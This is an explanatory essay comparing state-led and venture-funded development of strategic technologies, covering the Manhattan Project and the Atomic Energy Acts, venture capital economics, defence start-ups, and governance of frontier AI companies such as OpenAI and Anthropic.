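# State-led and venture-funded development of strategic technologies

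## What state-led and venture-funded development mean

A strategic technology is one that a government thinks will affect its military or economic power relative to rivals. Examples include nuclear weapons, satellites, advanced computer chips and artificial intelligence. Most are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Both governments and privately funded companies have led the development of such technologies. The US government paid for, directed and owned the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs in 1945, while companies with private investors built today's most capable AI systems.

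State-led and venture-funded development are near opposite ends of a range of ways to fund and control technology development. In a state-led programme, a government pays for the development, directs it and usually owns the result, even when companies do the work under contract. A venture-funded firm initially grows using money from investors, who buy shares and expect to sell them later at a profit.

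In the United States, development has shifted towards the private sector. Kris (2026), in *Non-State Entities and National Security*, notes that the US government played a key part in developing microelectronics, radar, satellite navigation and the internet, whereas companies now often lead in cloud computing, advanced chips, biometrics and autonomous systems. Kris concedes that people can overstate the shift, since states probably still lead in cryptography.

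### The forms between the poles

Most organisations that develop strategic technologies are neither pure state programmes nor pure private ventures. Seven forms cover most of the ground.

| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | The state owns the site and employs the scientists | The Vaccine Research Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
| Government-owned plant run by a contractor | The state owns the site and sets the goals; a contractor employs the staff | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons |
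| Defence contractor | A private company sells mainly to its own government and to militaries that government approves | Lockheed Martin, maker of the F-35 fighter |
| Mixed public–private company | The state and private investors both hold shares | The chipmaker TSMC at its founding, with the Taiwanese government and the Dutch firm Philips as shareholders |
| State-backed firm | Private owners keep the company, but state loans or subsidies help it grow | Solyndra, a US solar-panel maker that went bankrupt despite Energy Department support |
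| Venture-funded firm | Investors buy shares early and hope to sell them at a profit | Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models |
| Listed company | Anyone can buy the shares on a stock exchange | Microsoft |

At a contractor-run plant or laboratory, the government sets the objectives and keeps controls over security, safety and spending, while a private organisation manages daily operations. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project. The government used it to recruit outstanding scientists, and Congress kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Because the contractor employs the staff, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to them.

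*Government Research* (Traficonte, 2025), a legal study of research that the US government carries out itself, treats contractor-run laboratories and those staffed by civil servants as one type of institution, because both depend on a federal sponsor and do similar work in similar ways. This grouping is reasonable for a study of innovation, but it hides a difference that matters for a study of control. A contractor is a separate organisation with its own managers, and a government can replace it without closing the laboratory.

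The rows of the table also overlap, and companies move between them. Lockheed Martin is both a listed company and a defence contractor. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, a public research body, spun out TSMC in 1987, as Eesley (2026) recounts in *Why leading on AI innovation means thinking beyond 'market freedom'*. TSMC's shares now trade on stock exchanges. Two companies with the same legal form can also have quite different relationships with a government. Kris points out that traditional defence contractors earn their money from the US government and approved foreign militaries, so they have strong reasons to go along with what officials want. Microsoft and Amazon depend on civilian and foreign customers, so they are freer to refuse.

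Some evidence suggests that whether a research organisation is public or private explains only part of its behaviour. In *The environments of U.S. R&D laboratories*, Bozeman and Crow surveyed 966 American laboratories and sorted them by their mix of political and market influence instead of by sector. Sector explained red tape well, but the mix of influences explained more about the laboratories' scientific output and cooperation with others.

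### Paying, owning and directing

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating payment, ownership and direction as a package. Often they come apart.

Patent records can be used to count how often public or private funding leads to public or private ownership. *The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) uses a register of more than 7 million US patents that records who funded and who owned each invention. About 97% of the patents were privately funded and privately owned, and 1% were funded and owned by the government. The other 2% were publicly funded but privately owned, and the paper estimates that they account for roughly 20% of the medium-term fluctuations in US productivity and economic growth. These estimates are correlations over time, with many other economic conditions held constant, so they suggest a large effect but don't prove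 one. Patent records also leave out inventions that companies keep as trade secrets.

PageRank, the algorithm at the core of Google's search engine, belongs to the 2%. The National Science Foundation, a US government funder, supported the Stanford University research behind it. A private company then built its business on the result without direction from any public agency. Since 1980 a US law, the Bayh–Dole Act, has let small businesses and non-profit bodies keep ownership of inventions they make with federal money. Gazzani and colleagues found that the government's share of patents from Defense Department funding also fell, from nearly all in 1950 to about 20% in 2015.

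AI has a similar history. *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, Glickman's history of US support for computing, describes how an office that the Pentagon's research agency opened in 1962 turned AI from a set of small projects into a large field. At several points, companies gave up on AI because a commercial product looked too far off, and federal money sustained work on speech recognition, language processing and image processing. Until recently, Glickman writes, the federal government supplied most of the funding for AI and related research. This funding did not give the government a share in the companies that later profited.

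The Moderna COVID-19 vaccine is another private product with public money behind it, and public employees also helped develop it. Traficonte describes how a team of civil servants at the Vaccine Research Center identified the viral protein that the vaccine should target, then paired it with the company's messenger-RNA technology. The NIH collects patent royalties, but the vaccine carries only the company's name.

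A government can also fund and own a research organisation while letting others direct its work. Senior scientists in the NIH's own laboratories get about four years of funding at a time and choose their projects almost freely, and reviewers judge those choices afterwards. Anthony Fauci used that freedom in 1981 to redirect his whole research programme towards a new illness, later named AIDS, before anyone knew how far it would spread. Conversely, the state can direct a company it doesn't own. AT&T, the American telephone company, had private owners throughout the 20th century, but Kris cites it as a regulated monopoly from a period when companies important to security often had little choice but to comply with the state.

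An agency that pays for a company's research can write conditions into the contract, but it needs some other source of leverage when the company pays for the research itself. Spending figures suggest that this is why direction by contract has become harder. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (NCSES, 2026), the official US count of research and development, reports that business funded about three-quarters of the work in 2024 and the federal government less than a fifth. Companies also perform a smaller share of federally funded research than they once did. Their share fell from nearly 60% in 1963 to 19% in 2023, when both universities and the government's own laboratories performed more.

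### Five questions about control

"Control" is therefore too vague a word to carry much argument. It is more useful to ask five things about any technology and the organisation that builds it:

1. Who can see the work?
2. Who decides what is built?
3. Who may use it, and for what?
4. Who can stop it?
5. Who answers to the public?

Deciding, permitting use and stopping are decision rights, meaning legal or practical powers over the technology. Seeing the work confers no authority, but officials who cannot see a project will use their other powers late or badly. Answering to the public means that someone outside the organisation, such as voters or a legislature, can demand an explanation for a decision and penalise the people responsible if it was a bad one.

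Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, is an example of state-led development. The US government owns it, and a company called Triad National Security runs it under contract to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons. By contrast, a young AI start-up that relies on venture capital is an example of venture-funded development.

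The government can see more of the work at Los Alamos than at the start-up. NNSA keeps a field office for the laboratory and grades the contractor every year against an agreed plan, most recently in its *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). The public sees much less, because NNSA redacts parts of the report before publishing it. At the start-up, outsiders see what the company chooses to show them and what the law requires it to disclose. Even a government may not know how an AI company uses its own models before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies give officials "targeted visibility" into this internal use in return for privileged access to government resources. The government does not need to offer such a bargain at Los Alamos. Legal requirements have not been reliable either. A federal order once required developers of large models to share safety-test results,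 but the government had revoked it by mid-2025, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) described private AI development as having very little government oversight.

**Deciding what to build.** The government sets the laboratory's goals, with some input from the contractor on the details. For Livermore, the other main US weapons-design laboratory, NNSA's plan for fiscal year 2026 has signature lines for the contractor's president and two federal officials, and a revision added new goals for the second half of the year. Projects can still fall behind schedule. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that campaigns against the weapons programme, reports that combined delays on NNSA's construction projects grew from 9 years to 30 within three years, partly because of poor management by contractors. At the start-up, the founders and the board choose the product, under pressure from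 investors who want the company to grow. They don't need an official's approval in advance unless a particular law requires it.

State-led and venture-funded development differ in who controls how the technology is used. Los Alamos designs nuclear warheads, but the military holds them and only the president can order their use. A start-up chooses its customers and writes its own terms of service, which may also bind the government. Anthropic barred the use of its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Defense Department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. Kris reports that courts have divided over whether the designation was lawful.

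In a state-led programme, Congress can stop a weapons project by refusing to fund it, and the Energy Department can change the contractor or end the work. The department uses its powers sparingly. Its Office of Science, which oversees civilian laboratories under the same kind of contract, reviews whether it still needs each laboratory at least every five years, yet it has listed two contracts, dating from 1962 and 1965, that it had never opened to competition. A start-up's board can halt a project quickly, and its investors can decline to put in more money. A government that wants to halt the project has to find a legal power that applies, and even if it succeeds, rival companies can carry on with similar work.

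**Answering to the public.** Triad reports to NNSA, which answers to the energy secretary, the president and Congress. Voters elect the president and Congress, but secrecy weakens accountability at every level. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, NNSA began restricting access to its evaluation reports in 2019 and posted them online only because the group sued in 2022. The start-up's directors answer chiefly to shareholders. Customers, journalists and courts can put pressure on them, but voters cannot remove them.

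### One owner, or several checks

On this comparison, the weapons laboratory seems easier for a government to govern. The main disagreement in the subject is whether it is also easier for the public to govern, and both sides have serious arguments.

The argument for a state programme starts from its single owner, which means there is one chain of command to instruct, one budget to cut and one set of secrets to guard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares possible owners of advanced AI, argues that companies would make decisions affecting all of humanity with little guarantee of sharing the benefits, that they are less secure than states, and that competition pushes them to hurry. Kris objects on democratic grounds that when companies can enable or veto a state's defence work, power has moved to people who do not answer to voters, whether or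 not one likes the company's policy.

The argument against a single owner is that fewer people are in a position to catch its mistakes or resist its abuses. The same comparison of owners concedes that a national AI project would concentrate power and that someone could misuse it to undermine democracy. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), replacing several projects with one would reduce racing between Western developers, but it would also leave fewer outsiders with both the skill to spot malpractice and a motive to expose it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The project and the government would also become less independent of each other. Kris, who worries about unaccountable companies, also worries that a state that dominates technology firms gains reach into news,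 science and markets as well as defence.

The dispute is partly about whether rules can constrain a single owner once it has become very powerful. A government could build checks into its own programme, for instance by letting private companies sell access to its technology. Forethought objects that the owner could reverse such checks because they would rest on policy, whereas rival projects limit one another simply by existing. The dispute is also about how far ordinary regulation can restrain a race between companies. If it can do so without much difficulty, the case for a single owner is much weaker. Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear.

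## How the Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Act put a technology under state control

The US government's control of the atomic bomb is the closest historical match for the single state owner in that dispute. From 1942 to 1945 the government paid for the bomb, owned the plants and materials used to make it, and decided how to use it. Congress turned this wartime arrangement into peacetime law in 1946 and began to let private companies into the field in 1954.

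### From a committee to an army command

Chemists in Berlin found in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium atoms, and within months physicists in several countries saw that a chain reaction of such splits might power a bomb. President Roosevelt set up a small Uranium Committee in October 1939, after a letter from Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard, but the committee achieved little for years. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts US spending before the autumn of 1942 at $15 million, less than a hundredth of what the country spent afterwards. In 1941 the committee's chairman filed away a British report on the feasibility of a bomb without showing it to his own scientists, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

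In October 1941 Roosevelt decided to speed up work on the atomic bomb and limited policy decisions to a small group. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, the group consisted of the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff and two scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The Army took charge in June 1942, and General Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers took command in September. On 28 December Roosevelt approved building full-scale plants. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan on 6 and 9 August.

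Most of the effort went into making the explosive. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and separating it is very laborious because it is chemically identical to the rest. Plutonium, the alternative, forms inside a nuclear reactor and is easier to purify, but a plutonium bomb is much harder to design. The project pursued both materials, and it tried several uranium separation methods at once so that one failure would not delay the bomb. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the programme differed from a large company in that it secretly put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes.

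Ord counts $1.83 billion of Manhattan Project spending up to the end of August 1945, which is about $30 billion in 2016 money and equal to about nine days of American war spending. Other histories round the figure up to $2 billion. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60% of the money, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington State, took 20%. Los Alamos, the design laboratory and best-known site, took 4%. The workforce peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, nearly one American in a thousand, and around half a million people worked on the project in total.

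### Money that most of Congress could not trace

Bush warned Roosevelt that having to defend the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the project, so the first money came from funds Roosevelt could spend at his own discretion. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, quotes the warning in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*.

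The factories needed far more money than that. In an internal memo, the under secretary of war, Patterson (1945), wrote that the money had come from the Corps of Engineers' budget and from an account for "Expediting Production". When the War Department wanted more, officials mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret session. In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million in an innocuous clause, and according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* only eight legislators knew what it was for. Senator Harry Truman questioned the expense, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, persuaded him to drop his investigation, as the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts. Truman learned what the money was for only after he became president in April 1945.

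The secrecy was incomplete. Many constituents worked on the project, and Patterson observed that members of Congress had heard a good deal about it from them. Members knew that something very large was going on, but without knowing its purpose they could not judge whether the cost was sensible. Bush had guessed $400 million when Roosevelt approved the expanded effort, and the final bill was five times as much. The overrun doesn't prove bad management, since nobody had built such a machine before, but Wellerstein is right that almost nobody outside the project was in a position to question it.

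### Contractors, compartments and patents

Nearly everyone who built the bomb worked for contractors rather than directly for the government. Ord's peak figure includes only contractors' employees and excludes several thousand military staff. DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and other companies and universities ran the remaining sites under contract. The government owned the sites, the machinery and the product. *Classification under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of nuclear secrecy, describes how the Army limited what suppliers learned by splitting up blueprints, forbidding them to make and assemble certain equipment in the same place, and spreading orders for raw materials across many firms to hide their purpose.

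Groves enforced compartmentalisation within the project, which meant that each person learned only what the job required. The civilian scientific administrators who oversaw uranium research in 1940 had introduced this rule to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets, though scientists often blamed the Army for it. Groves tightened the rule, and he also liked it because he thought leading scientists who knew the whole project would be "frittering from one thing to another". His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, later recalled saying in 1950 that a project of this kind needed secrecy to avoid interference with its command, and that a government could impose such secrecy only in wartime.

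The rule slowed the work at least once. The Naval Research Laboratory had a pilot plant for enriching uranium by thermal diffusion, and Groves knew about it by December 1942, but the Army did not adopt the method until 1944. Szilard told the Senate that the information got through because at least two scientists broke the rules. He also claimed that, without compartments, the United States would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe, but this was a guess from an aggrieved witness. The evidence for the thermal-diffusion delay is stronger, since a Navy scientist also testified to the Army's lack of interest.

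Officials also worried that scientists who owned patents might try to control how others used their inventions, and that someone abroad might file first (WVIA 2008). The project therefore filed its own patent applications under an obscure law that allowed them to stay secret, which Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* describes as an ad hoc attempt at legal control. The filings probably made no difference to the war, since Szilard had patented the chain reaction and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936, and Ord finds that this had almost no strategic effect. They served more as a precaution for peacetime, when the secrecy might end and companies would want to build reactors.

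### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The first bill for peacetime control, drafted by the War Department, left much of the power with the military. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge led the opposition, and the bill failed. Congress instead passed *An Act for the development and control of atomic energy*, better known as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which became law on 1 August.

A five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Army's plants and laboratories on 1 January 1947. The president appointed its members with the Senate's consent, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. The armed forces had a liaison committee that could object to the commission's decisions, and if the secretary of war or of the navy agreed, the dispute went to the president. The commission could make bombs only at the president's express direction, renewed at least once a year.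 *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) traces the idea of a single agency for development, production and control to an American plan for international control that failed to win Soviet support. It also records that military work took most of the commission's time and budget for two decades.

Congress built the monopoly around bomb material by giving the commission ownership of all "fissionable material", which meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the commission judged capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. If a private researcher lawfully made some, the commission became its owner and paid compensation. The commission also owned every plant that could produce enough for a weapon. Companies could mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer it once mined. Except for small-scale research, the commission could not license any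 activity that produced fissionable material, even as a by-product. This ruled out private nuclear power, because uranium reactors produce plutonium as they run.

Congress banned new patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. It revoked existing ones and promised to compensate their owners.

The Atomic Energy Act defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission chose to release. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it exists, whether a federal laboratory or a private citizen produced it. A person without a security clearance could in principle make a discovery and then have no right to possess it. Anyone who passed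 such data on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. An early draft of the bill had left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators could not find a workable line between them.

In practice the rule has depended heavily on voluntary compliance. In 1950 the AEC objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American*, and the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. When the magazine *The Progressive* refused to comply over a similar article in 1979, the government won a preliminary injunction but then dropped the case because essentially the same information had appeared elsewhere. *Classification under the Atomic Energy Act* describes this as the only time the government had sued a private party that refused to comply, so the courts never settled the extent of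 the power.

### What Congress opened in 1954

By the early 1950s many officials saw the government monopoly as a handicap. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that they feared Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first and win influence over countries that needed electricity. They also wanted to show that the technology behind the hydrogen bomb had a constructive use. A shortage of energy had little to do with their view. Companies told Congress that they could make no progress without access to secret data.

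The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private firms to own reactors under licences of up to 40 years, provided that no foreigner controlled the firm. The government would own the fuel and lend it to them. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Atomic Energy Commission could suspend licences, take back its material and order a private plant to operate, with compensation for any damage.

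| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fissionable material | Government owns it all and may lend it for research and medicine | Government owns it all and may also lend it to licensed power companies |
| Plants and reactors | Government owns all but small research facilities | Firms may own licensed facilities |
| Patents | None on producing the material or on weapons | None on weapons |
| Test for releasing secret data | Release must not harm national security | Release must not pose an "undue risk" |
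| Sharing with other countries | No exchange on industrial uses until Congress finds that safeguards work | Reactor data under formal agreements, but no weapon designs |

Companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because the plants were certain to cost more than coal or oil plants and executives worried about accidents. The AEC offered research help and seven years of fuel without charge, and by August 1955 five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build. Some Democrats in Congress thought this was too slow. In 1956 they proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants itself, but they narrowly lost the vote.

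The new law also left one agency, the AEC, to make weapons, promote the nuclear industry and protect the public from it. Within two years, the AEC granted a construction permit for an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie despite the reservations of its own safety advisers. Walker and Wellock conclude that the agency's competing duties gradually damaged its credibility on safety. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body.

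### Spies, and the secrets that got out

Wellerstein remarks that secrecy hid the project from Congress and the public but not from Joseph Stalin. Aftergood (2014) notes that the Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. Information also got out without spying. A minerals yearbook for 1943 disclosed that physics laboratories had used most of that year's uranium for research on isotopes as a source of energy. Soviet scientists also noticed that nuclear physicists had stopped publishing in American journals, and correctly inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

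Soviet intelligence learned much more. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of the British report that the American committee had not acted on. In 1943 Soviet scientists learned from espionage that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium, which they had wrongly ruled out, and that it would make plutonium for a bomb, which they had not known. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the spies obtained 10,000 typed pages in all.

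Ord reports the usual estimate that all this saved the Soviet programme, which tested its first bomb in 1949, one to two years. He concludes that if even a project as secure as Los Alamos loses its key ideas within about two months to two years, a leading AI developer cannot plan to build powerful AI first and then use its lead to make that AI safe. He allows that the Soviet success may have depended on unusual conditions, such as the appeal of communism to educated people in the 1930s.

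### Germany's defeat and the scientists' protests

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany never mounted a real production effort, and it surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first American test, but the work continued. According to Wellerstein, the purpose had already drifted from deterring a German bomb to using an American one, and the target had moved to Japan. He says there was very little debate because fewer than a dozen people had any say in wartime policy. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. Ord defends the original race as reasonable given what people knew at the time, which seems fair, but this does not justify the later drift in purpose.

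The scientists who objected had almost no effect. Roosevelt had decided in 1941 to keep scientists out of policy, and Bush told them not to discuss it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr interested Roosevelt in telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to prevent an arms race, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea. In June 1945 a panel of four senior physicists looked for a harmless demonstration that might persuade Japan to surrender, and reluctantly reported that it could not find one. On 17 July, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender and give it a chance to accept them before using the bomb. The petition never reached him, and according to Ord, Groves fired many of the signatories in response.

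Within months of Hiroshima, the project's scientists helped defeat the War Department's atomic energy bill, because they could now talk to newspapers and to Congress. Years of secrecy rules had not made them politically inept. During the war, the president had full power to stop the project, but the scientists who wanted to stop it had no way to reach anyone else with influence over him.

### The break with Britain

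The American programme badly needed British ideas. It went two years without considering the type of uranium bomb that eventually worked, until British scientists explained it. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec in 1943 to share the work, but the agreement was secret, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 without having seen it. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada had just broken, and legislators did not want to share. The Act prohibited exchanging information even on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked, and its Restricted Data rules covered weapons.

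Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, which had stolen information that Britain had helped to produce. Resources explain part of that gap, but the case also shows that a legislature can unknowingly break a promise the executive made in secret. Even in 1954, Congress let allies learn only the outward characteristics of American weapons, such as size, weight and explosive power.

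### Ownership, scarce material and consent

Much of this control came from the physics of the bomb rather than from state ownership. Groves told the Senate in 1945 that obtaining the uranium or plutonium had been the hardest task, harder than building the bomb, and the project's budget supports his claim. Someone with a complete set of stolen drawings would still have needed plants like those at Hanford or Oak Ridge to produce the material. Uranium ore was also a bottleneck, at least for a while. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, and the Soviet programme was so short of it that captured German stocks brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. By contrast, a thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run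 it.

The gas centrifuge gives some idea of what happens when enrichment plants get smaller. Wartime teams gave up on using centrifuges to enrich uranium, but small groups made them work after the war, and they proved about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives. In the 1960s four American companies, none of them owned by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), were researching centrifuges privately with its permission. The AEC asked them to stop, and they did. In 2001 the energy secretary ruled that privately produced information about enriching uranium with lasers was Restricted Data. Here the government relied on its legal power over information and on the companies' willingness to cooperate.

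Congress also let private firms own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964, both under licence, without losing control of the bomb. No private company has built a nuclear weapon. This is decent evidence that licensing and inspection can replace state ownership where the dangerous material is rare, bulky and hard to make, but weaker evidence about technologies that don't depend on such a material.

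Scientists' consent mattered more than the official chain of command suggests. In 1940, American physicists began withholding papers because they were afraid of Hitler, although the government's uranium committee had declined to impose censorship. One of those papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and went on relying on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Nichols likewise thought such secrecy was possible only in wartime, although the Cold War sustained much of it. Wellerstein, who is tired of calls for new Manhattan Projects (there are now such calls for AI), thinks only a threat comparable to a Nazi bomb could justify another.

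State ownership did make a large difference to the decision about using the bomb. A regulator can forbid a private owner to do something, but it usually has to bargain for the owner's help. In August 1945 Truman had nobody to bargain with, because even DuPont, which had made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, had no right to restrict how the government used it.

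## How venture funding works and who decides inside the companies it builds

In 1946, the year Congress put atomic energy under state ownership, the Harvard professor Georges Doriot and a group of Boston civic leaders founded American Research & Development to invest in young businesses that had grown out of the war. Most business historians date the modern venture capital industry from its founding, according to *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020). The industry took off only after 1979, when the US Labor Department ruled that pension managers could put a little pension money into risky funds without breaching their duty of prudence. Fewer than one American company in 200 gets venture capital, yet 47% of the 4,109 companies in Lerner and Nanda's sample of stock-market listings from 1995 to 2018 had received it.

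### The ten-year fund

A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments. The fund usually lasts eight to ten years, with an option to extend it by a year or two. The firm has about five years to buy shares in young companies and the rest of the time to sell them, either on a stock exchange or to a larger company buying the business. It typically charges an annual fee of 1.5% to 2.5% of the fund and keeps about 20% of the profit.

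Venture firms release money in stages. A start-up gets enough to reach some goal, such as a working prototype, and then must persuade investors to fund the next stage. Investors can therefore end a project by declining to put in more. They also take seats on the board and have traditionally demanded contracts that let them replace managers, which they often did. Lerner and Nanda cite a study which found that companies did better after new airline routes made it easier for their existing investors to visit. This suggests that the oversight helps and that venture firms do more than pick winners.

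Even the best venture firms lose money on over half of their investments, and a few huge successes bring in most of the returns. Suppose a fund raises $500 million and aims to triple it, so that it needs $1.5 billion. Suppose also that it owns 20% of one big winner when it sells, and that its other companies return almost nothing. The winner then has to be worth

$1.5 billion ÷ 0.20 = $7.5 billion.

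The target is higher if the firm keeps 20% of the profit. For the outside investors to still triple their money, the fund needs $1.75 billion, so a company in which it owns a 20% stake has to be worth $8.75 billion. That stake is hard to keep because each new round of funding creates new shares. A fund with 25% of a company drops to 20% once new investors own a fifth of it.

A company that sells for $500 million would make its founders rich, but this fund would receive only $100 million, a fifteenth of what it needs. Its managers would rather the company took a small chance of becoming enormous than a good chance of becoming solid and profitable.

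The fund's deadline also encourages speed. If it invests in its third year, when the company is worth $50 million, it has seven years left, and the company's value must slightly more than double every year to reach $7.5 billion. Two years of extra safety testing would use up more than a quarter of that time. Delay also lowers the annual return. Money that triples in five years gains about 25% a year, compared with about 12% if it takes ten.

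A start-up wants to hide its methods from rivals, and a private company is required to publish little about itself. But it also has to impress future investors, which gives it a reason to show its results. Outsiders therefore tend to learn what the technology can do long before they learn how the company built it or what went wrong. General Groves could keep even the existence of the Manhattan Project secret because he didn't have to raise money from investors.

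### What venture capital funds badly

Lerner and Nanda admire the venture model but worry about the narrow range of technologies it suits, the small number of investors who control the money, and a decline in oversight.

Venture investors prefer uncertainty that they can resolve quickly and cheaply. A software company can put a product in front of customers within months. A new battery material may work in the laboratory years before anyone knows what it will cost to make in bulk. From December 1991 to September 2019, venture investments in software earned 24% a year before fees, compared with 17% for hardware, 13% for health care and 2% for clean technology. Biotechnology attracts investors despite its slow pace because clinical trials show fairly clearly whether a drug works, and investors can estimate what an approved drug will earn.

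Charles River Ventures' investments show how much the range of venture funding has narrowed. In the early 1970s the firm spread its first fund over 18 companies, including makers of an electric car, pig-farming systems and birth control for dogs. By December 2019 about 90% of its listed investments were in information technology. Patents filed by venture-backed companies are also more concentrated than those filed by others. From 2008 to 2017, the ten most common classes made up 48% of venture-backed companies' patents, compared with 24% for the top ten classes among all other patents.

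Venture capital is also concentrated among a few investors. Of 985 venture investors active in the United States in 2018, the top 50 had raised half of the group's $284 billion over five years. Including less traditional investors, such as the Japanese company SoftBank, raises the top 50's share to 68%. These investors influence even deals they take no part in, because small funds that back a company early depend on larger ones to pay for later rounds. Lerner and Nanda also found that, among partners of the biggest firms who sat on company boards, 91% were men and three-quarters had attended an Ivy League university, Caltech, MIT or Stanford. It is less clear how much this affects which technologies are funded, and they call for more research.

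The evidence that investor oversight has declined is weaker, but the question matters most for who makes decisions inside companies. During the 2010s, venture firms competed for the most promising founders by offering them friendlier terms, including weaker powers for investors. Mutual funds, hedge funds and other newcomers supplied over three-quarters of late-stage money between 2014 and 2016. One of their managers might hold shares in hundreds of companies and have little experience of governing any. Lerner and Nanda point to Uber, Theranos and WeWork, whose founders raised enormous sums with little formal oversight before losing their jobs. They find the decline in oversight puzzling, because investors who value it could have competed by paying more for their shares instead.

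### Venture money in defence

Venture investors have moved into weapons, even though weapons seem a poor match for a ten-year fund because there is one main customer and it buys slowly. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* cites widely differing estimates of how much they have invested. The *Wall Street Journal* put venture investment in military and aerospace companies at about $6 billion a year, while the *Financial Times* counted $33 billion for defence start-ups in 2022, up from about $16 billion in 2019. The *New York Times* gave a total of $125 billion over four years, or about $31 billion a year. The newspapers probably differed in what they counted as defence, so the growth in investment is better established than the amount.

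Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX, all venture-backed, have won major Pentagon contracts, though most of the money still goes to five older contractors. A venture-funded defence start-up usually chooses the product itself, builds it with investors' money and then looks for a government buyer. For the Hanford plutonium works, by contrast, the Army approached DuPont.

Rebellion Defense, an American software start-up, began raising venture capital before it had won a single contract. Two years after its founding, it had raised $150 million and was valued at $1 billion. It hired lobbyists and former Pentagon staff, and its future depended on selling the military an AI tool for spotting threats on the battlefield. The Pentagon declined to fund the tool in 2023, and the chief executive resigned. The government did not bail the company out, so investors bore the loss, whereas taxpayers usually pay when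 a traditional contractor goes over budget. The Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained US military policy, reads the case as a warning that the government might bail out a start-up it had come to depend on. That could happen, but the lobbying seems the more immediate concern, because investors need the government to place a large order before their fund's term ends.

### OpenAI's board and the week it lost

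Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, began with investors' money and soon needed more than venture funds could supply. SoftBank's Vision Fund, by far the largest venture fund of its time, had $100 billion for all its investments. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion before it listed on the stock market, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Founders hold much of the control in these companies, along with bodies that the companies set up to guard a public mission.

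OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a non-profit board that could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023, the board fired Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. The staff revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. An independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concern about AI safety had not prompted the decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

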